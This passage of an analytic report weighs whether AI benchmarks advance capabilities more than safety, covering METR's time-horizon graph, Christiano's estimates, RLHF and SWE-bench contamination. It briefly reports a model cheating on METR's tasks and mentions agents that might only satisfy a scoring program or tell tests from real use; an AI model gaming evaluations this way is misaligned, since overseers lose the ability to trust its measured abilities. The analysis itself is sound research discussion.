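One could therefore leave such benchmarks unchanged and ask researchers to hold the model constant. Ren and colleagues reply that norms of this kind tend to be weak. Early research on image models' robustness to corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for general ability, but later work drifted towards metrics that did not. Another example is a question-answering part of the bias benchmark BBQ, which has a capabilities correlation of 76.8%. Its creators present it as a contrast to the part that measures bias, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety metric. Ren and colleagues prefer benchmarks that control for capabilities by design, because these don't rely on researchers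 following a norm.

They also say that researchers in anomaly detection commonly do hold the model constant. It seems reasonable to rely on that norm in anomaly detection but not for a score that companies publish in product announcements. But then the verdict depends on who will use the benchmark and how, and the correlation was supposed to let us judge a benchmark without predicting that.

### Dangerous abilities and the direction of the scale

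The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. More capable models answer more of the questions correctly. Ren and colleagues reversed the scale so that more correct answers give a lower score, which is why the correlations in the table are negative. If we scored the biology questions as ordinary knowledge, the same answers would give a correlation of 87.5% instead of −87.5%, and the benchmark would go from one of the lowest correlations in the study to one of the highest.

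The reversal makes sense because no developer would advertise a model's improved knowledge of pathogens as a safety achievement, so scaling doesn't produce a false claim of progress. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that safety benchmarks are normative, meaning that they judge a model's potential for harm. GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-2, but one may judge it worse because it could produce harmful outputs, such as weapon designs, that GPT-2 couldn't.

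Because the correlation is negative, a developer can't improve the safety score just by scaling. But at 87.5%, the correlation is also strong enough that WMDP largely ranks models in reverse order of capability, so the test is hardly independent of general capabilities. Ren and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are not prone to safetywashing, which is right if the worry is that capability gains will be advertised as safety progress. The benchmarks may still affect capabilities, since somebody who wanted a model to know more biology could use the same questions and try to increase the number of correct answers.

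### Warnings and low correlations

A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability can also be useful for decisions. Suppose more capable models always do better on a test of whether models give dangerous medical advice, so the correlation is 100%. A hospital choosing a model still needs to know whether the best one gives dangerous advice in 1 case in 10 or 1 in 10,000. The hospital can't learn this from the models' ranking. The test result has value if it could change the hospital's choice. It would have less value if the hospital could already predict the error rate from a model's general capability, but that requires knowing the models' error rates and not just their ranks.

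Because Spearman's correlation ignores the size of differences, it can also exaggerate the danger of safetywashing. If five models score 90.0, 90.1, 90.2, 90.3 and 90.4 in order of capability, the correlation is perfect, but a gain of 0.4 points would be hard to present as much progress on safety. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by regarding a benchmark as usable for safetywashing when both the correlation and the slope are high.

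A low correlation may mean only that the benchmark is bad. A benchmark that assigned scores by tossing coins would have an expected capabilities correlation of zero. Ren and colleagues say that a low correlation does not necessarily indicate a benchmark's quality. R-Judge shows how selecting for a low correlation could mislead. Specificity has the lowest correlation with MMLU of the scores above, but a model that calls every record harmless gets a perfect specificity of 1 while missing every unsafe one. Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's success rates on harmless and unsafe records, gives that model only 0.5, but balanced accuracy has a 0.71 correlation with MMLU. F1 has a similar problem. Wang and colleagues calculated that a model that calls every record unsafe would get an F1 of 0.690, higher than five of the 21 real models they tested.

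A safety benchmark could have a capabilities correlation of zero and still have many common defects. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only predefined, known risks. For 79%, the main or only metric is a proportion of passes or failures, which counts a mild insult and a workable recipe for a poison as one failure each. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those justify their levels on principled grounds. Yu and colleagues also warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users.

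### What publishing a benchmark changes

The correlation describes how existing models score, not how publishing the benchmark affects later models. In principle, a researcher could calculate it for a test that nobody else ever sees, and it would be the same the day before publication as the day after.

A benchmark's correlation with general capabilities can understate or overstate how much it advances them. Suppose a new benchmark tests whether an agent stays within its permissions during a week of unsupervised work, and every current model fails on the first day. Their scores differ only by luck, so the correlation is close to zero. But teams that want to do well on it may first have to build agents that can work for a week, which would be a large gain in general capabilities. Another programming benchmark, added to the many that already exist, might have a correlation of 90% without changing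 any team's plans.

The contractor's programming problems would probably have a high correlation too, so the second view, unlike the first, can distinguish them from a test of sycophancy. But the correlation would be just as high if the developer had never used the problems.

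## Third view: the test must count what a benchmark leads others to do

On the third view, a benchmark's effects are only the things people do because it exists, so a test must count those actions to measure any of its effects. The contractor, on this view, has done capabilities work if the developer uses scores on the contractor's programming problems to guide training, but not if the developer loses the problems and never uses them.

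Anything that people other than a benchmark's authors do with the benchmark or its results is a downstream use. To count downstream uses, dS and dC have to compare two possible worlds instead of two models:

dS = expected safety with the benchmark − expected safety without it

dC = expected capabilities with the benchmark − expected capabilities without it

The strict and trend forms then apply as before. Both numbers must be estimated, which requires some account of who will act on the benchmark and why.

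One participant in a forum discussion put the view strongly, writing that work on benchmarks had been a core method of increasing capabilities for at least ten years, and that measuring capabilities was at best a distraction for anyone who wants advanced AI to have the goals people intend. After objections, the participant limited the claim to benchmarks of things that developers have some reason to optimise. This limit is sensible because few companies want to advertise that their model has improved at harmful tasks, such as planning a poisoning.

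### Incentives, attention and information

The incentive route begins when a developer sees a rival's model above its own in a public table of scores. Its managers assign staff and computing power to whatever the benchmark tests, because they expect a high score to impress customers, investors or future employees. The next model is better at those tasks and, if they need planning or reasoning, probably at many other things too. The second view, in which benchmarks are goals for developers, relied on the same competition.

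People disagree about how strong this incentive is. An employee of a large developer wrote in a discussion of time horizons that outsiders exaggerate how much such companies care about benchmarks, because ordinary users choosing between two companies' models don't know or care about the results. This is plausible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the argument applies less to investors, or to a research team that wants its work noticed.

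Attention to a benchmark can influence people who are not yet committed to AI. An investor who thought AI was a fad might see a result, change their mind and buy shares in a developer, which would spend the money on chips and staff. A researcher might change fields for the same reason. One participant in the 2025 forum discussion *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?* pointed out that a benchmark meant to alarm such doubters, by convincing them that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, may also convince them to fund it.

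The information route is hill-climbing by a developer's own staff. They see which tasks a model fails and adjust the training data or method, which they can do without training on the tasks themselves.

Detailed analysis of failures could be more useful for this than a single score. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), a podcast interview, Rein described labelling dozens of models' attempts at SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems from real software projects. He wanted to know whether its tests reject solutions that work, or accept solutions that break other code. The answer could help a regulator decide how far to trust a published score and a developer decide what to fix.

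Each of these routes can also improve safety. Developers might compete over how easily people can monitor their models, an alarming result might persuade a legislator to act, and a developer might learn that its safeguards fail. The third view therefore requires an estimate of a benchmark's effects on both safety and capabilities, and doesn't condemn benchmarks in general. The most public attempt at such an estimate concerns a single graph.

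### What METR's time-horizon graph measures

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could cause catastrophes by acting on their own. In March 2025 it published a graph of the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, not how long the model spends on them. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* gives the example of a model with a 50% time horizon of four minutes, which succeeds half the time on tasks that typically take people four minutes.

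To find a model's horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then runs the model on the same tasks. It fits a logistic curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and k describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the chance is 1/2. Suppose h is two hours and k is 1. The model then has a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour task. Its 80% time horizon, the length at which it succeeds four times out of five, is only 30 minutes.

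The graph plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates. On most benchmarks, a long trend is hard to see because models reach the top of the scale. Understanding AI notes that since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% on the knowledge test MMLU, and the differences could be noise. The time a task takes humans has no maximum, so METR could draw one line through six years of progress, which showed the horizon doubling about every seven months. Rein also considered a faster recent trend, with a doubling every four months. He started from roughly two and a quarter hours for GPT-5 and projected 16 hours by autumn 2026.

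The measure has limits that are easy to forget when looking at the line. A model with a 50% horizon of a day still fails half of day-long tasks. METR (2026) says in a note on the method's limitations that it cannot estimate horizons for 99% reliability without much larger and better benchmarks. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. It takes the graph's influence as a sign that flawed research can easily win over even experts.

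On the third view, such flaws don't reduce the graph's effects. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* says that many people misread the study as confirmation that artificial general intelligence is near. If an investor buys shares because of that misreading, the developer can still spend the money.

### The argument that the graph speeds up progress

The essay *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (24 June 2026) makes the case against the graph. Its author had made one of METR's tasks and had become less proud of that kind of work. The author asks whose decisions the graph informs. Safety researchers use it to plan their work and to judge what a model might be able to do. But the author thinks that the best-known writing about the graph emphasizes safety no more than other writing on advanced AI does, and that some of it encourages investment.

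The essay's main evidence is a January 2026 article by Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia. They cited METR's measurements and called the performance of agents on long tasks the "one exponential curve to bet on". Assuming that the length of tasks agents can complete keeps doubling every seven months, they expected agents to "reliably" complete tasks that take a human expert a full day by 2028, year-long tasks by 2034 and century-long tasks by 2037. The essay's author reasons that venture capitalists follow one another, so METR's graph has probably brought more money into AI. The author also cites an *Atlantic* article that used the graph as evidence against an AI bubble, and an OpenAI employee's remark that stock markets had come to depend on it.

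These examples show that investors and commentators used the graph to explain their views, but not that anyone would have invested less without it. Sequoia could have pointed to revenue or to the agents themselves.

In the second argument, the author compares the time-horizon graph to Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at regular intervals. Gordon Moore, who founded a semiconductor company, called his law "kind of a self-fulfilling prophecy" in 2000. Once the industry accepted a rate of progress, each company expected its rivals to keep to it. Each invested enough to avoid falling behind, so the rate held. The author thinks the graph is likewise both a prediction of progress and a cause of it.

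This argument requires only that investors and managers come to regard the trend as the normal pace and spend accordingly. It holds even if no developer trains on METR's tasks, so keeping the tasks private would not answer the objection. It also holds if no developer aims for a longer horizon, though the author thinks that some do and that this contributes to short-term progress.

The author doesn't oppose all evaluation, and praises METR's work on monitorability, meaning how easily people can oversee what a model is doing. In the author's view, a monitorability score differs from a time-horizon score because it reflects an opinion about how AI development should go. Developers that compete for a better monitorability score make their models easier to oversee, while competing for a longer time horizon makes models more capable.

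### Replies in defence of the graph

A reader who replied beneath the essay pointed out that METR published the graph on 19 March 2025, after developers had released every model from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The graph can't have influenced those models, so it didn't create the trend it first described. But it could still have affected later models. Moore's law also began as a description of the past, and became a target only when companies started planning around it.

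The same reader argued that the trend is more like a law of physics than like Moore's law, because it reflects how capability depends on computing power, data and model size, which nobody can change. The reader seems to confuse that relationship, which may well be fixed, with how much computing power developers buy each year. Developers choose that amount, and their choice depends on what investors believe.

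Another reply was that the graph is useful for safety. METR had extrapolated the time horizon to conclude that, if the trend held, six more months of development after GPT-5.1 would pose low risk for the threats it had considered. It had also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so much on the tasks that METR could not properly measure the model's time horizon, and had called for deeper access to the developer's systems. On this account, METR does express opinions about development, and the time horizon helps it form them.

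In an earlier discussion of the graph, someone said it was one of the benchmarks they would least want developers to optimise, because it rewards working independently for a long time on the kind of tasks involved in AI research. A member of METR's staff, speaking in a personal capacity, replied that companies already believed AI might soon do much of the work of improving AI, and were aiming for it. The staff member said the public hadn't known what companies believed, and learned it from the graph.

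The staff member also described what would happen if the graph's main effect were to speed up development. Companies would ask METR how to make their models better at acting independently, business customers would choose models by time horizon, and companies' plans would include targets such as a 16-hour horizon by the second quarter. None of this seemed to be happening. Moore's law probably sped up chip-making because companies could plan for the next generation of chips, but the staff member thought planning for a given time horizon was much harder.

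This is the best of the replies because it makes clear what evidence would count against the graph. It answers worries about incentives and information well, but worries about attention less well. An investor who sees the graph in a newspaper doesn't need to ask METR anything, and the Sequoia article is roughly the kind of evidence we would expect if attention mattered.

METR had taken some precautions. It didn't colour the graph by company or publish a leaderboard, and it kept many of the tasks private, though largely to stop models from learning the answers. It could have gone further by publishing less often, seeking less publicity or deliberately making a worse benchmark. The staff member found none of these options appealing at the time, but conceded that they might become appealing later.

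### Why people who count the same effects disagree

Someone can accept all three routes and still think that a capabilities benchmark does more good than harm. In the February 2026 thread on whether benchmarking has a positive expected value, Guthmann argued that benchmarks improve forecasts, help to verify international treaties, show when to raise an alarm and indicate which defences people need to build. Guthmann weighed these benefits against faster AI development and doubts about whether the United States and China wanted to coordinate at all and whether a number could create enough political pressure. Guthmann did not decide whether benchmarks raise or lower investment, since disappointing results could lower it.

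The comments were short and more pessimistic. Michael Dickens thought faster development was by far the biggest downside. He guessed that politicians respond more to obvious abilities, such as writing good code, than to benchmark scores, though he said he had no experience of conversations with them. Nick Laing found the question very hard but thought the answer was probably negative. He thought a benchmark would do good overall only if it contributed to a slowdown or a change of policy, which he considered unlikely.

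Others expect policymakers to respond to benchmarks. One participant in the 2025 discussion argued that restrictions on AI need thresholds, and that many policymakers would favour much more regulation if they thought AI was going to matter. They might therefore agree in advance to rules that take effect only when a model reaches a certain score. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, makes a similar case for "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises specific safeguards if its models reach a given level of ability. Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. If-then commitments need accurate evaluations to determine when a model has reached the specified level.

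Suppose both sides agree that a benchmark will add 4 points to general capabilities (dC = 4), and the usual trend is half a safety point for every capability point. Someone who expects governments to act on the results might put dS at 3, which leaves 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the benchmark passes the trend form. Someone who shares Laing's doubts might put dS at 1, which leaves −1, so the benchmark fails. The disagreement here is about politics, and a better measurement of the benchmark's effect on developers wouldn't resolve it.

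A benchmark's effect also depends on which audience it influences more easily. *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* argues that the graph strengthens governments, investors and AI companies at the expense of the general public. Most people who would look at such a graph already use AI and have a fair idea of what it can do, while an investor can act on the trend immediately. But the paper accepts that governments do learn from the graph, calls this the best counter-argument, and expresses uncertainty about the overall balance.

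A commenter in another debate thought that investors would be harder to sway than politicians. The commenter argued that large funds already hold a lot of AI shares, and sound management limits how much more they can put into one industry. A politician, however, has to either support a measure or not, so one more piece of evidence can change a vote. Another participant replied that developers now need so much money that investors will want regular signs of progress before they provide more.

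### Christiano's estimate of costs and benefits

In July 2023, Paul Christiano wrote *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* to make the case for publication, at the request of the evaluation team that later became METR. He guessed that the benefits were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. This guess rests on a high estimate of the benefits, since he thought a realistic improvement in people's understanding of AI could reduce the risk by tens of percent. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions. They may also wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use, and so trust safeguards that don't work.

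He also thought that acceleration did less harm than it seemed to. Many people were already trying to build more powerful AI as fast as they could, and shortages of chips and trained staff limited how much extra enthusiasm could speed them up. He thought that agreement and clarity about what models could do would affect policy more than extra enthusiasm would affect the pace of development.

Much of Christiano's argument concerned language model agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them carry out multi-step tasks. In 2023 companies were spending billions on larger models and far less on agents. He feared an "overhang", in which agents stay weak for lack of effort until somebody invests a little and AI suddenly becomes much more capable. Improving agents earlier would use up the easy gains, so progress would be slower later, when the systems would be more dangerous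 and time to prepare would be more valuable.

He gave rough numbers for this. Speeding up agents by one day might give back half a day later, and a later day might be worth twice as much as a present one. If r is the number of days given back and v is the value of a later day in present days, then

net value of speeding up by one day = r × v − 1

With r = 0.5 and v = 2, this is 0, so the acceleration does neither good nor harm. Christiano was open to values of r from 0 to 0.9, which give results from −1 to 0.8. He thought v might be much higher than 2, but also that progress on agents would draw investment into AI generally. He ended up ambivalent about accelerating agents, and advised against doing it deliberately to improve safety.

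The estimate's value for r is out of date. Christiano noted that r should be higher for neglected areas and below zero for those that already receive heavy investment. Agents were neglected in 2023, but by 2026 Sequoia was telling readers to bet on them. If r is now −0.2, the same formula gives −1.4, which makes acceleration clearly harmful.

Christiano also considered agents unusually safe, because they work through steps that people can read and understand. A commenter on his post doubted this, expecting developers to train whole agents by reinforcement learning instead of assembling them from readable parts. That forecast looks reasonable, since Rein later asked in an interview how much of current progress came from reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. But the commenter still thought sharing information about capabilities was good overall. One can reject Christiano's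 claims about agents and still accept his argument that society is safer when more people know what AI can do.

That argument may be weaker now too, because Christiano thought the benefit would be especially large in the few years after 2023, when most of the risk came from people being taken by surprise. Rein told AXRP that he did not know how long capability measurements would remain useful for estimating risk. If evaluators already know that AI systems can do AI research very effectively, they learn little about how dangerous the systems are from a longer time horizon. They would need to know whether people can monitor and control the systems.

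METR has started to work on such questions. Its *February 2026 progress report* describes plans to study whether models are likely to take catastrophic actions in practice, not only whether they could. METR also still studies capabilities. In August 2026 it announced commitments of around $71 million for projects that include studying autonomous capabilities and evaluating monitoring systems. The research institute Epoch AI also continues to build benchmarks. Its *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) asks about AI's economic impact and the fundamental drivers of its capabilities. Policymakers might want to know about both, but learning what drives capabilities would be at least as useful to a developer as to them.

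### Measuring progress inside a developer

Christiano assumed that the people who build AI learn least from published results. A dispute later in 2026 put this in doubt. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the time-horizon study, announced in *Thomas Kwa's Shortform* that he was leaving METR for OpenAI. He would measure and model recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. He wanted to tell the world whether this was imminent, and thought he could do that better with OpenAI's data.

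One critic called this "pure capabilities work", because OpenAI could use a new graph from an author of the famous graph to raise money. Another critic agreed, but for a different reason. This critic thought many of OpenAI's own researchers did not yet take recursive self-improvement seriously, and that good measurements would persuade them to work harder towards it. According to this critic, a senior Anthropic employee had estimated that Anthropic would move about twice as fast if all its staff fully believed in what they were building. The critic guessed that OpenAI might move four times as fast.

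These numbers are hearsay and a guess, but Kwa found them alarming and couldn't rule out the higher one. If they are roughly right, a measurement can speed up a developer by changing what its employees believe, and Christiano's assumption is wrong in the cases where the effect on capabilities would be largest.

Kwa accepted that his work could easily do more harm than good if his team couldn't publish anything meaningful within four to six months. A friend weakly favoured the move because he expected it to bring forward the day when society takes the danger seriously by more than it brings forward the day when it is too late to intervene.

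## Whether training methods and benchmarks differ in kind

The three views differ first on whether a benchmark is a different kind of thing from a training method. The first view depends on that difference. The difference matters much less on the third view, because most of the effects of either depend on other people. Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 paper ends with a questionnaire about a project's effect on existential risk, which they completed for five papers, including one on a training method and one that is mainly a benchmark.

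### The questionnaire and its completed examples

Six of the fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Two of them require the researcher to explain how the work improves safety more than general capabilities, and to describe a way it could speed up capabilities or the onset of existential risk. The other four are checkboxes. One asks whether the work would "improve or facilitate research towards" any of a long list of general abilities. Another asks whether general cognitive ability or education strongly predicts how well people do at the task. This resembles the correlation in the second view, but with people instead of models. None of the questions requires the researcher to give dS or dC.

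The completed forms give these answers:

| Work | Why it improves the balance | How it might hasten capabilities or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | It lowers ordinary accuracy and raises training costs | Other research found that it improved language models |
| Jiminy Cricket, a suite of text games | It adds few new environments for building capable agents | Its authors wrote faster code for sampling from GPT-2 |
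| Outlier Exposure, which trains anomaly detectors on varied outliers | Anomaly detection mostly doesn't affect general capabilities | It might feed into more efficient ways of choosing training data |
| Neural Cleanse, which finds and removes hidden triggers in a network | Its technique is too specific to be useful elsewhere | Armed forces might trust AI more |
| A proof that optimal agents tend to seek power | It has no capabilities externalities | None given |

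Adversarial training fits the original test best. During an image classifier's training, an algorithm slightly alters each image to cause the worst possible mistake, and the classifier learns to answer correctly anyway. According to the form, this reduces accuracy on unaltered images and requires considerably more compute. The form gives no figures, but anyone could measure both effects by training the same classifier with and without the method. In the report's notation, dC is negative.

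Jiminy Cricket consists of 25 adventure games in which an agent reads descriptions and types commands. Hendrycks, Mazeika and their coauthors annotated the games' source code to mark which actions are morally good or bad. According to the form, the games overlap with Jericho, an existing collection, so the paper adds few new environments for developing such agents' raw capabilities. The form also describes the faster sampling code as a contribution to capabilities research, but a minor one because other tools already gave similar speedups.

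Both answers about Jiminy Cricket concern how much the work adds to what other researchers already have. That is the third view's comparison, between a world with the benchmark and a world without it. Neither answer compares a model before and after a change, which counts against the first view as an account of what Hendrycks and Mazeika intended, though not as a reading of the two measurements they recommend. Jiminy Cricket is an imperfect example, because the paper also presents a training method, an "artificial conscience" that reduces immoral behaviour. One could test that part in the usual way, by comparing an agent's conduct and its progress in the games with and without the conscience.

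The forms are also inconsistent about other people's work. The form for adversarial training mentions the improvement in language models but discounts it, partly because it was a one-off with little room for further gains and partly because it was not part of the paper. If the second reason holds, a more capable agent that somebody else trained on the Jiminy Cricket games shouldn't count against the games either, but the Jiminy Cricket form lists this as a concern. The questionnaire doesn't explain why benchmark authors should consider other people's work if method authors may ignore it.

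### Training on human feedback

The best-known dispute about a safety method's externalities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the preference training that Hendrycks and Mazeika had criticised for making models smarter under the name of human values. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF on GPT-3. The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained the model to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the team used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that the reward model gave its answers high scores.

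Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where answers should use only the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax", and they removed much of it by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the last step of training.

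Later measurements on GPT-4 also found little effect on capabilities. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% afterwards. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports scores 3–5% higher for the base model than for the released one. If exam scores measure capability, dC is between slightly negative and 0.3 points, and RLHF passes even the strict form of the safety-capabilities test.

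The questionnaire would lead to a different answer, because its list of general abilities includes "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness", both of which RLHF improves. Customers pay for these abilities, though exams barely test them.

OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was trained with RLHF, in November 2022, and two months later it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his 2017–2020 work on RLHF at OpenAI. He argued that progress on more difficult alignment problems is hard without first putting basic solutions into practice. He also thought that RLHF was not very important to companies' revenue, since imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it anyway once it mattered to them.

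A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* disagreed about the revenue. The critic argued that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. Christiano attributed this success mainly to free public access, a conversational format and a better underlying model. After the critic explained that total AI investment might be $200–500 billion a year, Christiano was happy to accept a rise of 2–5%. He guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if ChatGPT had not been released. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because the new money would go more directly into building advanced AI.

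The exam results couldn't settle this, because the dispute is about what companies and investors would have done without the technique. The participants looked for other comparisons. OpenAI had trained one GPT-3.5 model to imitate highly rated answers and a later one with RLHF, and Christiano thought the difference in quality was real but modest. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which the critic believed had no RLHF, behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. But the belief about its training rested on an outsider's guesses, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it poorly.

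Another objection was that the safety researchers' work on RLHF achieved nothing if others would have developed it anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if somebody else would have done it eventually, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This seems right, and it also applies to someone who builds a benchmark that others would have built a year later.

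A supporter of laboratory measurement could reply that making a model more profitable doesn't make it more capable. One participant in a separate forum discussion argued along these lines. He wanted researchers to avoid advancing general capabilities, which they can measure, but didn't ask them to avoid every bad side effect, since any discussion of AI risk might draw attention and money to AI. But he also blamed the InstructGPT work for speeding up the arrival of ChatGPT and bringing billions into AI development. That complaint is about investment, which researchers could not have predicted from the exam scores. His opponent proposed judging safety research by its safety progress minus some multiple of the time by which it speeds up the arrival of advanced AI. This has the same structure as the trend form, but uses acceleration instead of the change in a model's score. The opponent meant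 it for training methods.

### Publishing what is inside a model

Interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model works internally, is also hard to classify. Finding the part of a network that copies a name from earlier in a text, for example, doesn't change the model, so dS and dC are zero for the same reason as with a benchmark. But researchers disagree about whether publishing such findings advances capabilities.

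In the same forum discussion, one side thought that work that really explained what models do internally was particularly likely to make them more useful. The other side couldn't name a case in which interpretability had made a leading model more accurate. A third participant expected such cases to appear, because understanding existing models could help others design better ones, and linked to a 2022 paper as an example. Someone replied that such clever ideas have mostly been irrelevant to progress, and that progress has come from training larger models.

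All of them were arguing about how a finding affects the people who read it. An unpublished finding can influence only the people who know about it, so an author who fears its effect on capabilities can keep it private, but that also withholds it from safety researchers who might use it or find a mistake in it. Someone who builds a benchmark has the same choice. A rule that exempts benchmarks because they leave models unchanged would also have to exempt interpretability and the proof about power-seeking, yet Hendrycks and Mazeika completed a form for that proof.

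### How a benchmark becomes a training environment

Some benchmarks need very little alteration before they can be used to train a model. SWE-bench is an example, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains how its scoring works. Each problem comes from a real bug report in one of 12 public software projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change to the code. A program then runs tests that the model can't see. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and others check that the rest of the software still works. The model solves the problem only if every test passes.

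A developer who wants to train on problems like this puts a copy of the code in an isolated computer environment and lets the model make several attempts at the same bug. The tests give each attempt a reward of 1 for a pass or 0 for a failure. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, the developer then calculates

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of all attempts at that problem

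If a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two pass, the average reward is 0.25, so each successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has −0.25. The training algorithm changes the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The developer repeats this over thousands of problems. If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time.

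The developer uses the same tasks and tests as the benchmark and adds a step that changes the parameters. With this step, the benchmark has all three features that, on the first view, only training methods have. The developer can keep an untreated copy of the model, knows how many problems the training used, and can expect another team that trains the same model in the same way to get a similar result, so it makes sense to compare M with M′.

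A developer who wanted an accurate score would avoid training on the test problems. But the procedure for making them works on any software project with a public record of bugs, repairs and tests, so a developer could make thousands of new problems from other projects to train on and keep the original ones for measurement. The benchmark would then contribute to capabilities mainly by supplying the procedure.

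A benchmark is harder to turn into a training environment if experts have to grade the answers by hand, because reinforcement learning requires more attempts than they can grade. An automatically scored benchmark of safe behaviour could also become a training environment, and might make models safer. For example, training could reward an agent for staying within its permissions, although the agent might learn only to satisfy the scoring program.

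### Answers that leak into training data

Developers can also train a model on a benchmark's contents unintentionally, because they pretrain on large amounts of public text and code. If that data includes the test questions or their answers, the model may memorize them, and researchers call the benchmark contaminated.

OpenAI investigated this in February 2026 for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench problems it had selected in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699. The audit began with 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details and so rejected correct fixes. For example, one problem's tests required a function name that the problem description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the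 tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't specify, and 5.1% had other faults.

The 59.4% comes to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. If nobody could solve any of these without inside knowledge, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter that wasn't in the description, yet the parameter appeared in the model's written reasoning, along with the approximate software version that introduced it.

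To look for memorised answers, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different developers about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 knew the correct repair and could vary its approach. A judge model rated how much the questioned model revealed, another check made sure GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away, and people reviewed the strongest examples that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem statement for at least some problems. OpenAI gives no overall rate of contamination, so the audit shows that leakage happened but not how much of any score it explains. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

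This is doubtful evidence that benchmarks act on models directly, because the repairs were already public as part of the software projects, and developers train models on those projects for other reasons. The models might have memorised many of the same repairs even if SWE-bench had never existed. One model reproduced a repair when given only the problem's identifier, but the identifier contains the project's name and the number of the original code change, so even this doesn't prove that the model learned from the benchmark.

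Remembering an answer also doesn't make a model much better at programming. OpenAI complains that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful improvements in real software work. Leakage can therefore change a model's parameters while adding little to its general capabilities. Its clearest effect is on the measurement, and anyone who used SWE-bench Verified as the capability score C would overestimate a contaminated model's capabilities.

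### Training on a leaderboard's data

Chatbot Arena gives developers training data while measuring their models. Each prompt goes to both models competing for the user's vote, so a developer that runs its own model for the leaderboard can collect every prompt sent to it. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests across 243 models. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of Arena data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, received 29.7% combined.

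To measure how much leaderboard data helps a model, researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training data that came from the leaderboard. They had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the same leaderboard. They also tested general knowledge on MMLU.

| Share of training data from the leaderboard | Wins on ArenaHard | MMLU |
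|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly. This is an ordinary comparison of M with M′, using data that a benchmark generated. If MMLU is the capability score, dC is −0.6, so the leaderboard data produced no capabilities externality. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are specific to the leaderboard. MMLU might miss some real improvement in conversation, just as exams miss much of what RLHF does.

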